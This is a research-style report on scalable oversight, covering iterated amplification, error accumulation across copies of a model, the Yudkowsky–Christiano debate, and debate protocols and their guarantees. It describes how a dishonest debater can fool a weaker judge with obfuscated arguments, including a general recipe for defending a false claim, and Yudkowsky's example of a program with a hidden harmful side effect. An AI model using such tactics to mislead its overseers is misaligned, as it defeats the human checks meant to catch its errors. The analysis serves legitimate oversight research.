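Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each piece of its input, called a token, into a list of numbers. It then updates all the lists in parallel, layer after layer, and each position can draw on information from other positions. The number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the input. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what transformers can compute. If the number of digits in a transformer's arithmetic grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, and it answers without writing anything down first, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems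 that polynomial-size circuits can solve in a constant number of layers, using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. The proof builds a small circuit for each part of a layer and combines them. The circuits include majority gates because attention, the mechanism that combines positions, takes averages.

TC⁰ lies inside the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory, which is provably smaller than PSPACE. So a single transformer that answers directly can't match every amplification tree of polynomial depth, however it is trained. The commenter's argument doesn't depend on EXP or a conjecture here, provided the same weights have to handle inputs of every length.

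Some trees can be flattened. To count the votes in an election, an overseer could split the ballots in half, ask for a count of each half, and add the results, which takes ten levels for about a thousand ballots. A transformer can do this counting in a constant number of layers, so distillation could in principle keep everything the tree gained. It is much less clear whether a tree can be flattened when each step depends on the result of the one before, as when overseers pass along the tape of a Turing machine. Most theorists doubt that every polynomial-time computation can be flattened, but Kolaitis and Sengupta list whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question.

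The model can also write intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and read them before it answers. The problems it can then solve depend on how many steps it may write for an input of length n.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Everything solvable in linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
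| A polynomial number | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

The rows of the table rest on slightly different assumptions about attention and precision. The results for longer chains come from having the transformer simulate a Turing machine, with the text it has already produced serving as the tape. At each step it writes down the machine's new state, the symbol the machine wrote, and the direction the head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, it adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position, looks for the last time the head was there, and reads off the symbol written then.

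Merrill and Sabharwal concluded in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that many sequential problems may need a linear number of steps. They cautioned that their results concern what a transformer can express and leave open what it will learn from training. Weights that solve a problem may exist even if no training run finds them.

Letting X write intermediate steps before it answers should therefore reduce what amplification loses in distillation. These steps could be the subquestions and their subanswers. That would work for the formula with three variables, whose tree has 15 questions, but with 50 variables the tree is far too long to write out. With a polynomial number of steps, X can solve only problems in P, which is provably smaller than EXP.

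A transformer can also gain extra steps by running its layers repeatedly without writing anything. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), these looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that a written chain of thought can do in the same number of steps. But the overseer would have no intermediate text to read.

Training pushes X strongly toward a short cut wherever one exists. Hubinger argues that X has to compress what its targets do, because otherwise amplification would be too inefficient to compete with other training methods. He also points out that heavy compression could make X stronger than the team it learned from. His proposal includes using the newest team to inspect X, and in that case a weaker system would be inspecting a stronger one.

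### How mistakes add up

If an answer depends on N steps, and each fails independently with probability e, then all of them succeed with probability (1 − e)^N. At a 1 per cent failure rate, the chance that every step succeeds is about even for 69 steps and about 37 per cent for 100. The ten-round team from the start of this report did the work of about 2.4 million overseers. For the team to have an even chance of getting everything right, each overseer could fail at most about once in 3.5 million times.

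The error formula is too pessimistic when some mistakes don't matter. In the tree for the three-variable formula, the overseer at the top needs a yes from only one of her two branches. If the case where x is true is correctly answered yes, the answer for the case where x is false doesn't matter. Only 6 of the 15 answers have to be right, so at an error rate of 1 per cent the final answer has at least a 94 per cent chance of being right, compared with an 86 per cent chance that all 15 are right. But the number of essential answers still grows quickly. For a true formula with 50 variables, alternating between "there is" and "for every" and with only one winning choice at each turn, about 100 million answers must all be right.

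The standard remedy is to ask several copies and take a majority vote. With three copies and a yes-or-no question, the majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which has probability 3e² − 2e³. If e is 1 per cent, this is about 0.03 per cent. A chain of 100 steps then succeeds 97 per cent of the time, but takes three times the work. Some systems that run language models through very long tasks use this kind of vote.

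But this calculation assumes that the copies of X make mistakes independently, even though they have the same weights and training. If all of them learned the wrong timetable for the number 5 bus, asking three of them gives the same wrong answer three times. The table shows how much this matters when each copy is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

| Chance that every step is right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
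|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Three votes, independent mistakes | 99.7% | 97% | 74% |
| Three votes, half of the mistakes shared by all copies | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| Three votes, all mistakes shared | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |

More voters hardly help with shared mistakes. If half of the mistakes are shared, a majority vote of a million copies would get all 100 steps right only 61 per cent of the time. Voting also makes a wrong answer more likely on a question that each copy gets wrong more often than right. If each copy is wrong 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 65 per cent of the time.

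Mistakes can also grow through repeated training, since each round's answers become the next round's subanswers. Suppose the overseer never errs but needs all five subanswers to be right, and each distillation adds an error rate of 0.1 per cent. X's error rate is then 0.1 per cent after the first round, and up to 0.6, 3.1, 15.6 and 78 per cent after the next four. If three copies vote on each subanswer and err independently, the rate instead settles at about 0.1 per cent. This works as long as distillation adds an error rate of less than 1 in 60. Above that, the upper bound on X's error rate keeps growing each round.

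So in theory, amplification can run for many rounds without accuracy collapsing, if distillation is accurate enough and mistakes are mostly independent. The second condition looks harder to meet. Rewording the question for each copy, or having the overseers split it up differently, might make the mistakes less alike. Neither would fix mistakes in the overseer's own answers, which every copy of X learned to imitate. The experiments on toy algorithms measured how accuracy changed over training, but their hand-written overseer made no mistakes of this kind.

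### Yudkowsky's challenge

The arithmetic counts every mistake as just a wrong answer. In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked whether an imperfect copy of a well-meaning person would still be well-meaning. MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* contains his critique and Christiano's replies.

Yudkowsky saw an advantage in exact imitation. Suppose we train a system to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube, and score it on whether the cube gets solved. The system could write a program that solves the cube and also uses the computer's memory chips to send a mobile phone signal. Checking that a program does what we want is much easier than checking that it does nothing else. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem because its output would have only the properties of that person's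 own work.

He asked how quickly this protection disappears as the copy gets less exact, and thought the answer depends on how the copy is inexact. A copy that behaves exactly like Christiano but with an IQ five points lower would probably be safe. A copy that merely passes for human in conversation gives no protection against flaws that people can't detect. If closeness means only a small numerical difference between outputs, he expected a clever adversary to find harmful outputs within that difference very quickly.

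Exact imitation is also hard, even for a more capable system. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky argued that a system able to imitate people exactly would need all of their abilities as well as its own, so it would already be dangerously powerful before anyone could use it to make AI safe.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible and said his approach did not rely on it. He argued that harmful behaviour comes from particular optimisation pressures within a system. He hoped to start with weak agents free of such pressures, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. The imitations would make plenty of mistakes, but he wanted to arrange things so that "being a lot dumber doesn't break alignment". He also proposed two tools to catch harmful side effects: an overseer that is smarter than the agent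 and can partly see how it thinks, and techniques for finding the situations in which an agent is most likely to behave badly. He called both hard problems and said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

Yudkowsky also doubted that combining well-behaved parts would produce a well-behaved whole. He imagined agents who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and are then switched off, and asked whether a long series of them could invent an advanced method for training neural networks. If they succeeded only by following rules they didn't understand, their good intentions wouldn't affect the result, just as good people operating the parts of a computer can't control what its program is for. Christiano accepted that well-meaning agents could carry out a harmful computation without knowing it. He thought the disagreement was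 about how far thinking can be split up, and proposed settling it by experiment.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples shows why rare faults are hard to find by testing. Suppose a team of imitations exchanges a quadrillion messages, and a billion of those messages each have a one-in-a-million chance of being replaced by something harmful. About a thousand messages would then be harmful every time the team runs. By his calculation, comparing the imitation with a million real answers, each of which took a person a full day of thought, would shift the odds that it is faulty by a factor of only about 2.7. Reaching odds of a thousand to one would take about seven million such days. Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a cleverer test could work with a small, fixed number of samples for each bad predictor.

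Yudkowsky called an imitation with imperfection D a D-imitation, and an imitation of a team of D-imitations a DD-imitation. He would take a practical interest in the method if, among other things, both kinds reliably kept the goodness of the people they imitated. This is harder for DD-imitations, because every round of distillation after the first copies a team of copies.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Christiano accepted that most of the difficulties Yudkowsky raised were real, and mainly disputed how hard they are to overcome. The error arithmetic favours Christiano to the extent that mistakes are independent, because voting can correct those. Yudkowsky was concerned with systematic errors, which every copy would share and voting would not remove. Christiano relies on the two extra tools to address these errors, so even by his account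 amplification alone would not be enough.

### Learning from a judge who is sometimes wrong

Most theorems about debate and amplification assume a model that has already learned to play well. Lechner and colleagues study how it learns, treating debate as an online learning problem in which questions arrive one at a time and the learner must answer each before getting feedback on that answer.

In each round, a debater called the Proposer answers a yes-or-no question, and a second debater, the Responder, argues back. A judge then decides whether the arguments support yes or no. The debaters never find out the true answer, and they don't know which arguments persuade this judge. They know only a set of judges that includes her. With any judge in that set, a Proposer with the right answer can win against any reply. Lechner and colleagues count how often the Proposer's answer is wrong.

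Winning as many debates as possible, the usual goal, is a poor goal for the Responder. In the worst case, the Proposer is right every time and argues perfectly, so the Responder loses every round whatever it does. Judged by this worst case, every strategy is equally good, including one that helps the Proposer defend wrong answers. In one small example, the expected number of mistakes under this goal is at least a quarter of the number of rounds. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the rounds that the Responder could have won, which lowers the expected number of mistakes in the same example to at most 1.5 across all rounds.

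Even with the better goal, opposed debaters can do much worse than cooperating ones. In another example, the learner faces one special question whose answer is unknown and endless ordinary questions whose answer is always no. On an ordinary question, the Proposer is sure to win only if it guesses a secret bit that is different for each question. Opposed debaters can make mistakes in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because the first verdict on the special question reveals its answer.

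The theorem shows only that the goal allows opposed debaters to learn badly. Because of the secret bits, no Proposer can avoid losing half of the rounds in the worst case, so one that tosses a coin every time the special question comes up does no worse by that measure than one that remembers the answer. An opposed Proposer with a better memory would learn just as fast as the cooperating pair.

The results on wrong verdicts are more worrying. Let d be the number of mistakes that the best deterministic pair of cooperating debaters makes in the worst case when every verdict is correct, and suppose that k verdicts are wrong. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every d there is a set of judges for which any learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to kd. They also give a randomised method, based on majority votes, that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average for any set of judges.

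In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each round, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly. If d is 20 and 1,000 verdicts are wrong, an ordinary learner would make about 1,200 mistakes and the debaters about 20,000, ignoring constant factors. If one verdict in a hundred is wrong, the ordinary learner's error rate falls towards 1 per cent over more rounds, while the debaters' can stay many times higher.

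A simpler example shows how wrong verdicts interfere with learning. Every question has the same answer, yes or no, and the debaters have to find out which. For each question there are four possible pairs of arguments, and exactly one pair, which the debaters can't identify, leads the judge to the wrong verdict. So three verdicts in four are right, and with an otherwise reliable judge the debaters can learn the answer with fewer than nine mistakes on average. If the judge is also made to give the wrong verdict in a randomly chosen third of the rounds, the chance of a correct verdict falls to 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The verdicts then carry no information about the answer, and the debaters can only guess. Over 3k such rounds, k of them corrupted, they make 1.5k mistakes on average.

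These theorems don't apply directly to amplification. In the basic form of amplification, X sees the team's full answer to every training question, which is closer to ordinary online learning. A wrong answer from the team does limited damage in that round, but it can reappear later as a subanswer and make new targets wrong. Neither kind of online learning covers that.

Approval-based amplification is a closer match, because X receives only a score for its own answer and may never see the right one. A score for how close X came to the overseer's answer contains more information than a yes or no, so the loss could be smaller than in debate. The bounds also concern the worst case, with questions and judges chosen to make learning hard. The comparison between cooperating and opposed debaters is slightly encouraging for amplification, where all the copies of X already work towards the same answer.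 If learning from scores is similar to learning from verdicts, more scores will not make up for an overseer who is often wrong, and developers would do better to make her scores more accurate.

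## When subanswers cannot be checked

An overseer can check one of X's subanswers by splitting its subquestion further, but she can't do this for a tree of millions of questions. Researchers hoped that she wouldn't need to, because a capable model that detected a wrong top answer could lead her to the mistake. When people tried this in debates, they found that both sides can know an argument contains a mistake without either knowing where it is.

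### A flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe tests in which people debated physics problems in front of judges who had got at least one easy physics question wrong. New rules stopped several tricks that dishonest debaters had used, but did not stop what Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew to be wrong, although neither could say which step was wrong.

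The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. RSA encryption is secure only as long as nobody can feasibly find such primes. Showing that the number isn't prime is easy, though, because some tests detect that a factor exists without finding it. For example, by Fermat's little theorem, if 91 were prime, 2^90 would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. It leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't produce its factors, 7 and 13.

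Suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. A number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so he splits the range up to the square root into two parts and claims that neither contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but his opponent can't tell which, because that would be a step towards factoring the number. If she challenges one part, he splits it again. Twenty rounds of splitting every part would give about a million parts, and he would be wrong about only one. If he chooses the parts so that each is equally likely to contain the factor, an opponent who picks at random catches him about once in a million debates.

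The judge can't rule against every long argument in which the opponent fails to find a mistake, because an honest argument can look much the same as an obfuscated one. Almost every step the judge checks in an obfuscated proof is right, just as every step is in an honest proof. A dishonest opponent can always say that a long, honest proof must contain an error somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring argument would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than following the proof behind a primality test. But for every physics question they studied, they could build obfuscated arguments that, as far as they could tell, looked the same as honest ones. The honest arguments were long too. Two had about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim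 to favour the honest side.

They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater chooses a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues for both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false. If A is false, the first is false and the second counts as true, because in logic an "if" statement is false only when its condition holds and its conclusion doesn't. The debater can split each claim again in a similar way, so ten rounds give 1,024 claims, one of them false. In a real debate, the debater would choose an A that sounds relevant.

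The theorems that put debate at PSPACE, or at NEXP with cross-examination, assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is like NP but with a checker who may toss coins. MA requires an argument short enough to write out in full. In their view, a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw in it if it were wrong, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

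It isn't clear how common the problem is outside these tests. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. Irving later commented that follow-up experiments on scalable oversight had too little power to detect obfuscated arguments.

### The same problem in amplification

Barnes and Christiano thought the problem might be an important limitation for amplification as well as debate. When a reader asked how, one of them replied that the equivalent in amplification is a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer. Without unpacking the whole tree, we can't always tell whether the model used such a decomposition and got a wrong answer, or used a good one and got the right answer. A promised post on the subject seems never to have appeared. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras,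 2025) also describes the problem as occurring in amplification, but its worked example is a debate.

In a variant of the factoring example, the overseer wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime. She splits the numbers up to its square root into a million ranges and asks a copy of X whether each range contains a factor. X can't factor large numbers, so it learns to answer no, which is right for all but one of the ranges. The overseer combines the answers and concludes that RSA-2048 is prime. If she had asked X this directly, it could have run a primality test and got the right answer, so in this case amplification made X's answer worse.

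The training penalty would barely reveal this. If X always gives "no" a probability of 99.9999 per cent, its average penalty over the million questions is about 0.000015. Having three copies vote on each part doesn't help either, because none of them can factor the number.

In debate, a dishonest debater chooses the bad decomposition, but nobody in this example is dishonest. In amplification, the overseer chooses the decomposition herself, or a model trained to imitate her does. That makes a deliberate trap less likely, but she could still pick a decomposition that X can't handle. The copies answer separately, so none of them can detect that the answers can't all be right.

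It would help if the copies reported probabilities. Each would give a one-in-a-million chance that its part contains a factor. These add up to one expected factor, so the overseer would see that the answers don't support her conclusion. But if X gave each step of a correct million-step proof the same chance of being wrong, she would have to reject that proof too.

### Writing out the whole argument

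One way to avoid the problem is to make a debater write out every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* models a task as a computation with T steps, some of which ask an oracle for a human judgement. One debater, Alice, writes down all the steps and predicts each judgement. The other, Bob, reads everything and points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

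The main theorem covers any computation of this kind. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater does about T log T steps of work, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 20 million steps for a computation of a million steps. The judge makes a constant number of human judgements, however large T is. A version of the theorem also covers tasks where Alice first has to find a solution, such as a plan, and then argue that it works, but it doesn't count the work of finding the solution.

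Human judgements are often noisy, so another version lets Alice predict probabilities. Suppose she is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because she thinks it is flawed. She gives a probability of 3/4 that a person would agree. If Bob objects, several people judge the study. Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 3/4.

This version requires that small errors in many judgements don't add up to a large error in the conclusion. If every judgement's probability shifts by up to some amount, the conclusion's probability must shift by less than K times that amount. The number of judgements needed grows as K², so the method saves effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. Even a constant number can be large, since with the constants in the published protocol the judge takes about 20 million samples of a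 single judgement when K is 1.

A more basic limitation is that someone has to write out an argument people could check. A model may have learned a shortcut that takes T steps, each of which would take another T steps to justify to a person, so the full argument has T² steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting Alice write out only her own T steps and then justify the one Bob disputes, which would take about 2T steps in total. But Bob may not know which step to dispute, which is the same problem that obfuscated arguments cause.

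The same post suggests that Bob could test whether Alice can answer questions of this kind. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice which part of the range contains a factor, which he knows but she can't work out. For some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, however, making up a question together with its answer is as hard as solving one. A reader pointed out that Alice could admit that she doesn't know the factors of Bob's number but still claim to know about the original number. The reply was that Bob would have to show that the two questions were about equally hard, and that nobody had yet found a useful way to formalise this.

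If Bob can find the flaw, the judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. Suppose the question is what a circuit outputs. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, its output and its two inputs. In a circuit with about a million gates, the number takes 20 bits and the three values take one bit each, for a total of 23 bits.

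There is little room to improve on this. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log n bits, and tossing coins can reduce that number by at most about three. But the theorems assume all-powerful debaters, who can always find the flaw. The paper leaves open how much a judge must read when the debaters' computing power is limited.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

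In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true, and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until they reach a question that the human judge can answer directly. Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error.

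Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number is prime and splits the range up to its square root into ten parts. Bob gives each part a 10 per cent chance of containing a factor. Alice can't find the factor either, so she can only pick a part and say that 10 per cent is too high. Nine times out of ten she gains 10 points, and the other time she loses 90, so on average she gains nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results about this game, for problems where people could in principle check a proof of whichever answer is correct. First, if Alice is honest, knows the answers to all her subclaims and splits the problem in a stable way, she can guarantee herself a minimum average payoff against any Bob. Second, if Alice often gives wrong answers, some Bob with not much more computing power than her can keep her average payoff below that minimum. Developers could therefore tell from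 Alice's payoff whether training had worked. If Alice must fix her strategy before Bob adapts to it, her best strategy gets more than 1 − 4ε of the questions right, where ε is the size of error a stable argument can tolerate. For ε = 0.01, that is more than 96 per cent.

Stability means that small errors in the subclaims have an even smaller effect on the conclusion. In the main theorem, if every subclaim's probability changes by less than ε, the conclusion's probability must change by less than half of ε. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, and they are independent, lowering the probability of each from 100 to 99 per cent lowers the conclusion's probability to about 90 per cent, so the argument is unstable. If a conclusion needs only a majority of 11 subclaims to be true, the same change makes almost no difference.

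If an honest Alice's argument isn't stable, Bob could make her conclusion look doubtful by changing each probability slightly, and she may lose even though she is right. But Bob can still beat a wrong argument, so an unstable problem makes the method less useful without making it less safe.

One way to make an argument stable is to replace each human judgement with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol can't check. Errors shared by all the pieces would cause the same trouble as mistakes shared by all the copies of X. Irving also stressed that Alice has to know the answers to her own subclaims, since otherwise one could restate a problem algebraically so that it always had plenty of independent evidence.

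Another reason for caution is that Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, which the theorem treats as a constant. Ignoring constant factors, if ε is 0.1 and the full argument has n² steps, there are thousands of subclaims per round, and Bob's computation includes a factor with thousands of digits. The proof also finds Bob's strategy by a procedure that requires the true answers at every step. It shows that a good strategy exists, but not that training would find it. Finally, the guarantee is about average payoffs, so the judge could still be wrong about a particular question.

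Beth Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post about the protocol, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, said the technical work impressed her. But she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions up. This seems fair, since the honest side can win only with arguments that tolerate small errors, and Barnes and Christiano had already suggested in 2020 that a judge could trust such arguments.

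### Sampling subclaims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 published papers on the subject support it. She says 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has about a one-in-four chance of catching her.

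If Alice had said that only 50 papers support it, a single wrong one would overturn her conclusion, and Bob's chance could be as low as one in 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob win outright if he shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in her subclaims.

Sensitivity is measured by fractional block sensitivity. Each subclaim gets a weight, so that any set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims under this rule. With 66 papers out of 99, it takes at least 17 reversals to lose the majority, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and the sensitivity is 66/17, or just under 4. If a conclusion needs all q of its subclaims, each must have a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is q. Bob picks subclaims at random in proportion to their weights. If the conclusion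 is wrong, he picks a wrong subclaim with probability at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

The debate then repeats this step on the subclaim Bob picked, and a person judges the last subclaim directly. If the sensitivity is at most ρ at each of d levels, one debate has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of catching a wrong answer. With a sensitivity of 4 and five levels, that chance is at least 1 in 1,024, while a full tree with 99 subclaims at each split would have about 9.5 billion questions at the bottom. The guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is Alice's best strategy whatever Bob does.

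Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. When every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the questions at the bottom are different, a reliable checker needs a number of judgements proportional to ρ^d. This holds even if the checker can see the whole tree and has help from an honest Bob.

The factoring argument fails the sensitivity test because a factor in any one part would refute it. But a correct proof that needs all of its many steps also fails. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might use the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice, but nobody has shown how.

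In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the opponent. A single prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a computation is correct, and both can ask an oracle for human judgements. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that this is impossible for computations in general. If the result depends on every oracle answer, the verifier has to check them all.

Their first solution is to consider only robust computations, where changing a small fraction ε of the human judgements never changes the result. A false result then requires more than ε of the judgements to be wrong, so random checks are likely to find an error. If ε is 5 per cent, 90 random checks will find at least one more than 99 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues consider robustness a reasonable requirement because people make mistakes, and a conclusion that depends on a few of their judgements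 wouldn't mean much.

Random checks alone aren't enough, because which question comes next may depend on earlier answers, so a dishonest prover could answer every question correctly but ask the wrong ones. The prover therefore has to show that the questions follow from the earlier answers, and send checksums at the start so that it can't change its answers later. In the version that is secure against provers with unlimited computing power, the number of judgements grows with the number of rounds of questions that depend on earlier answers. Another version needs fewer judgements, about 1/ε, but is secure only against provers limited to polynomial time.

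The second solution requires only one query to the oracle, but the oracle must be a polynomial of low degree. A database can be converted into this form, but human judgement can't, because there is no verdict on a transport plan when x = 7. Both solutions require everyone to agree on a precise description of the whole computation before the proof begins.

### A judge who makes mistakes

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that theories of debate and the single-prover protocols treat human judgements as defining what is correct. In their own model, a person checks a language model's claim and may make mistakes. For example, a conference organiser could check a schedule by picking one requirement at random, such as that a speaker isn't due in two rooms at once, and seeing whether the schedule meets it. She rejects the schedule as soon as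 a check fails.

Zhang and colleagues prove limits on both kinds of error, given limits on how often each check goes wrong. More checks make the organiser less likely to accept a bad schedule but more likely to reject a good one. Suppose a bad schedule fails one requirement in ten, and the organiser never misses a problem but reports a false one in 2 per cent of her checks. With 20 checks, she accepts the bad schedule 8 per cent of the time and a good one 67 per cent of the time. With 50 checks, these rates fall to 0.2 per cent and 36 per cent.

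This model requires a known limit on how often the judge errs in each check. It is less useful if she is always wrong about certain questions and nobody knows which. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* left this case open, and prover-estimator debate doesn't solve it either. In 2025, Irving proposed assuming that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions and letting Bob choose which of her answers to replace, up to that fraction. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that would survive any set of errors within that limit.

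Bob couldn't write out such a large set of questions. Instead, the protocol saves a copy of him before the debate, and the copy decides, one question at a time, whether to reject the judge's answer. Sampling questions at random shows whether the copy rejects too many. The copy may need to have worked out a great deal in advance, and Irving wasn't sure how to avoid that.

The fraction also depends on which questions are counted. A judge might be right about 99 per cent of the questions people normally ask, but debaters trained to win could steer every debate towards the other 1 per cent. Developers can see which questions come up in debates, but they would still have to assume that the judge rarely errs on them.

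A commenter raised another problem, which also affects the transport question. If the fraction covers all questions about all subjects, questions about one city's buses and tunnels may be far less than 1 per cent of them. Bob could then replace every answer that matters, and Alice could never win. The commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more time could sometimes produce better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the method stopped being useful and then lower it slightly. That would give them the largest safety margin that kept the method useful, but wouldn't show that the margin was large enough.

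### What amplification can use

Amplification does not reward any model for exposing another's mistakes. Some of these guarantees require an opponent that is rewarded for doing so, while others need only random checks.

| Method | What the argument must be like | What exposes a wrong answer | Can amplification use it without an opponent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Short enough to write out in full | An opponent who reads every step | No |
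| Prover-estimator debate | Stable | An opponent's probabilities | Only the idea of stability |
| Debate with a sensitivity limit | Not too sensitive at any split | Random sampling | Yes |
| Single-prover proofs | Robust, and described in full beforehand | Random checks and proofs that the right questions were asked | Yes, if the tree is fixed beforehand |
| Irving's rule for systematic error | Able to survive the worst set of errors | An opponent who chooses the errors | No |

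Doubly-efficient debate needs few human judgements because Bob finds the wrong step. Amplification could instead use copies of X to check every step, and Barnes and Christiano mention running a model trained to imitate a human over a complete written proof. But these checks would be only as reliable as X, and the honest side would no longer be guaranteed to win. In debate query complexity, the judge also relies on Bob to keep the amount of reading low.

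The sampling result is the easiest to carry over. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob only has to calculate the weights and pick at random, so the overseer or a simple program could do this. The overseer would record the subanswers that led to X's answer, reject any split that was too sensitive, and follow a random path down to a question she could judge herself. The proof works for any strategy Alice might use, so it would also apply if copies of X gave the answers. With a sensitivity of 4 and five levels, checking about 3,000 random paths would catch a wrong answer 95 per cent of the time.

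Like Bob, she could also ask questions whose answers she already knows. If X couldn't factor numbers she had made by multiplying primes, she would know not to rely on its answers about RSA-2048. This test would be easier than in debate if X had no incentive to hide which questions it can't answer.

The overseer could use random checks for the transport question if her choice rested on hundreds of separate estimates of waiting times and costs, and no small group of them could change the result. But whether a tunnel is safe may depend on every step of a long calculation. Without an opponent to find a wrong step, she or the copies of X would have to check every step.

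## Experiments that run the training loop

Running the training loop tests the decomposition and distillation claims together. Christiano and colleagues were the first to do this, in 2018, on five small algorithmic problems. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), described the idea as in its very early stages and the problems as toy ones.

### Five algorithmic tasks

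In each task, X reads a collection of facts, such as a list of links between points, and answers questions about it. The overseer, H, is a hand-written program that never has access to the whole collection at once. It can look up single facts, always with correct results, and it asks copies of X for everything else.

| Task | What X reads | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
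|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of a permutation | A rule that rearranges 64 items | Where does an item end up after k rearrangements, for k up to 63? | Ask about half of the rearrangements, then about the other half | 7,000 |
| Assignments | 64 definitions such as x := 3 or x := f(y, z), and a table for f | What is the value of x? | Ask for y and z, then look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
| Wildcard sums | A table with −1, 0 or 1 for every string of six bits | What do the entries matching `0**1**` add up to? | Replace the first star with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
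| Trees | Several separate trees on 64 points, each with one labelled point | Which label belongs to the tree containing x? | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | 64 points and 128 one-way links | How far is it from s to t? | Ask for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |

Most of these splits produce smaller questions, but to find the first step from s to t, the shortest-path program queries X with that same question. It gets a second candidate by querying X again or by picking a random neighbour of s. It then checks that both candidates are neighbours of s and keeps the one that is better according to X's distance estimates. The full tree of questions would be infinite, because the question leads back to itself. The program works by improving X's current answer slightly each time, and the facts it looks up prevent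 X from converging to an arbitrary consistent set of answers.

Four processes run at the same time. The first draws a question, lets the program answer it with X's help, and records every decision the program makes. The second trains H′, a model that imitates the program, on these records. In the third, H′ replaces the program and answers many more questions with X's help. The fourth trains X on those answers. H′ has to keep learning because the subanswers it receives change as X improves. To keep the training target more stable, these subanswers come from copies of X whose weights are averaged over about the last 1,000 batches.

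Training starts with problems of size 8, such as a permutation of eight items. The size increases whenever X matches at least 85 per cent of the team's answers, up to a maximum of 64. Ordinary supervised learning needs the same kind of curriculum to learn these tasks in a reasonable time. The 85 per cent rule compares X's answers with the team's, so developers could use it where nobody knows the right answers. But the size would also increase if X had learned the team's mistakes.

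### The 13th power of a permutation

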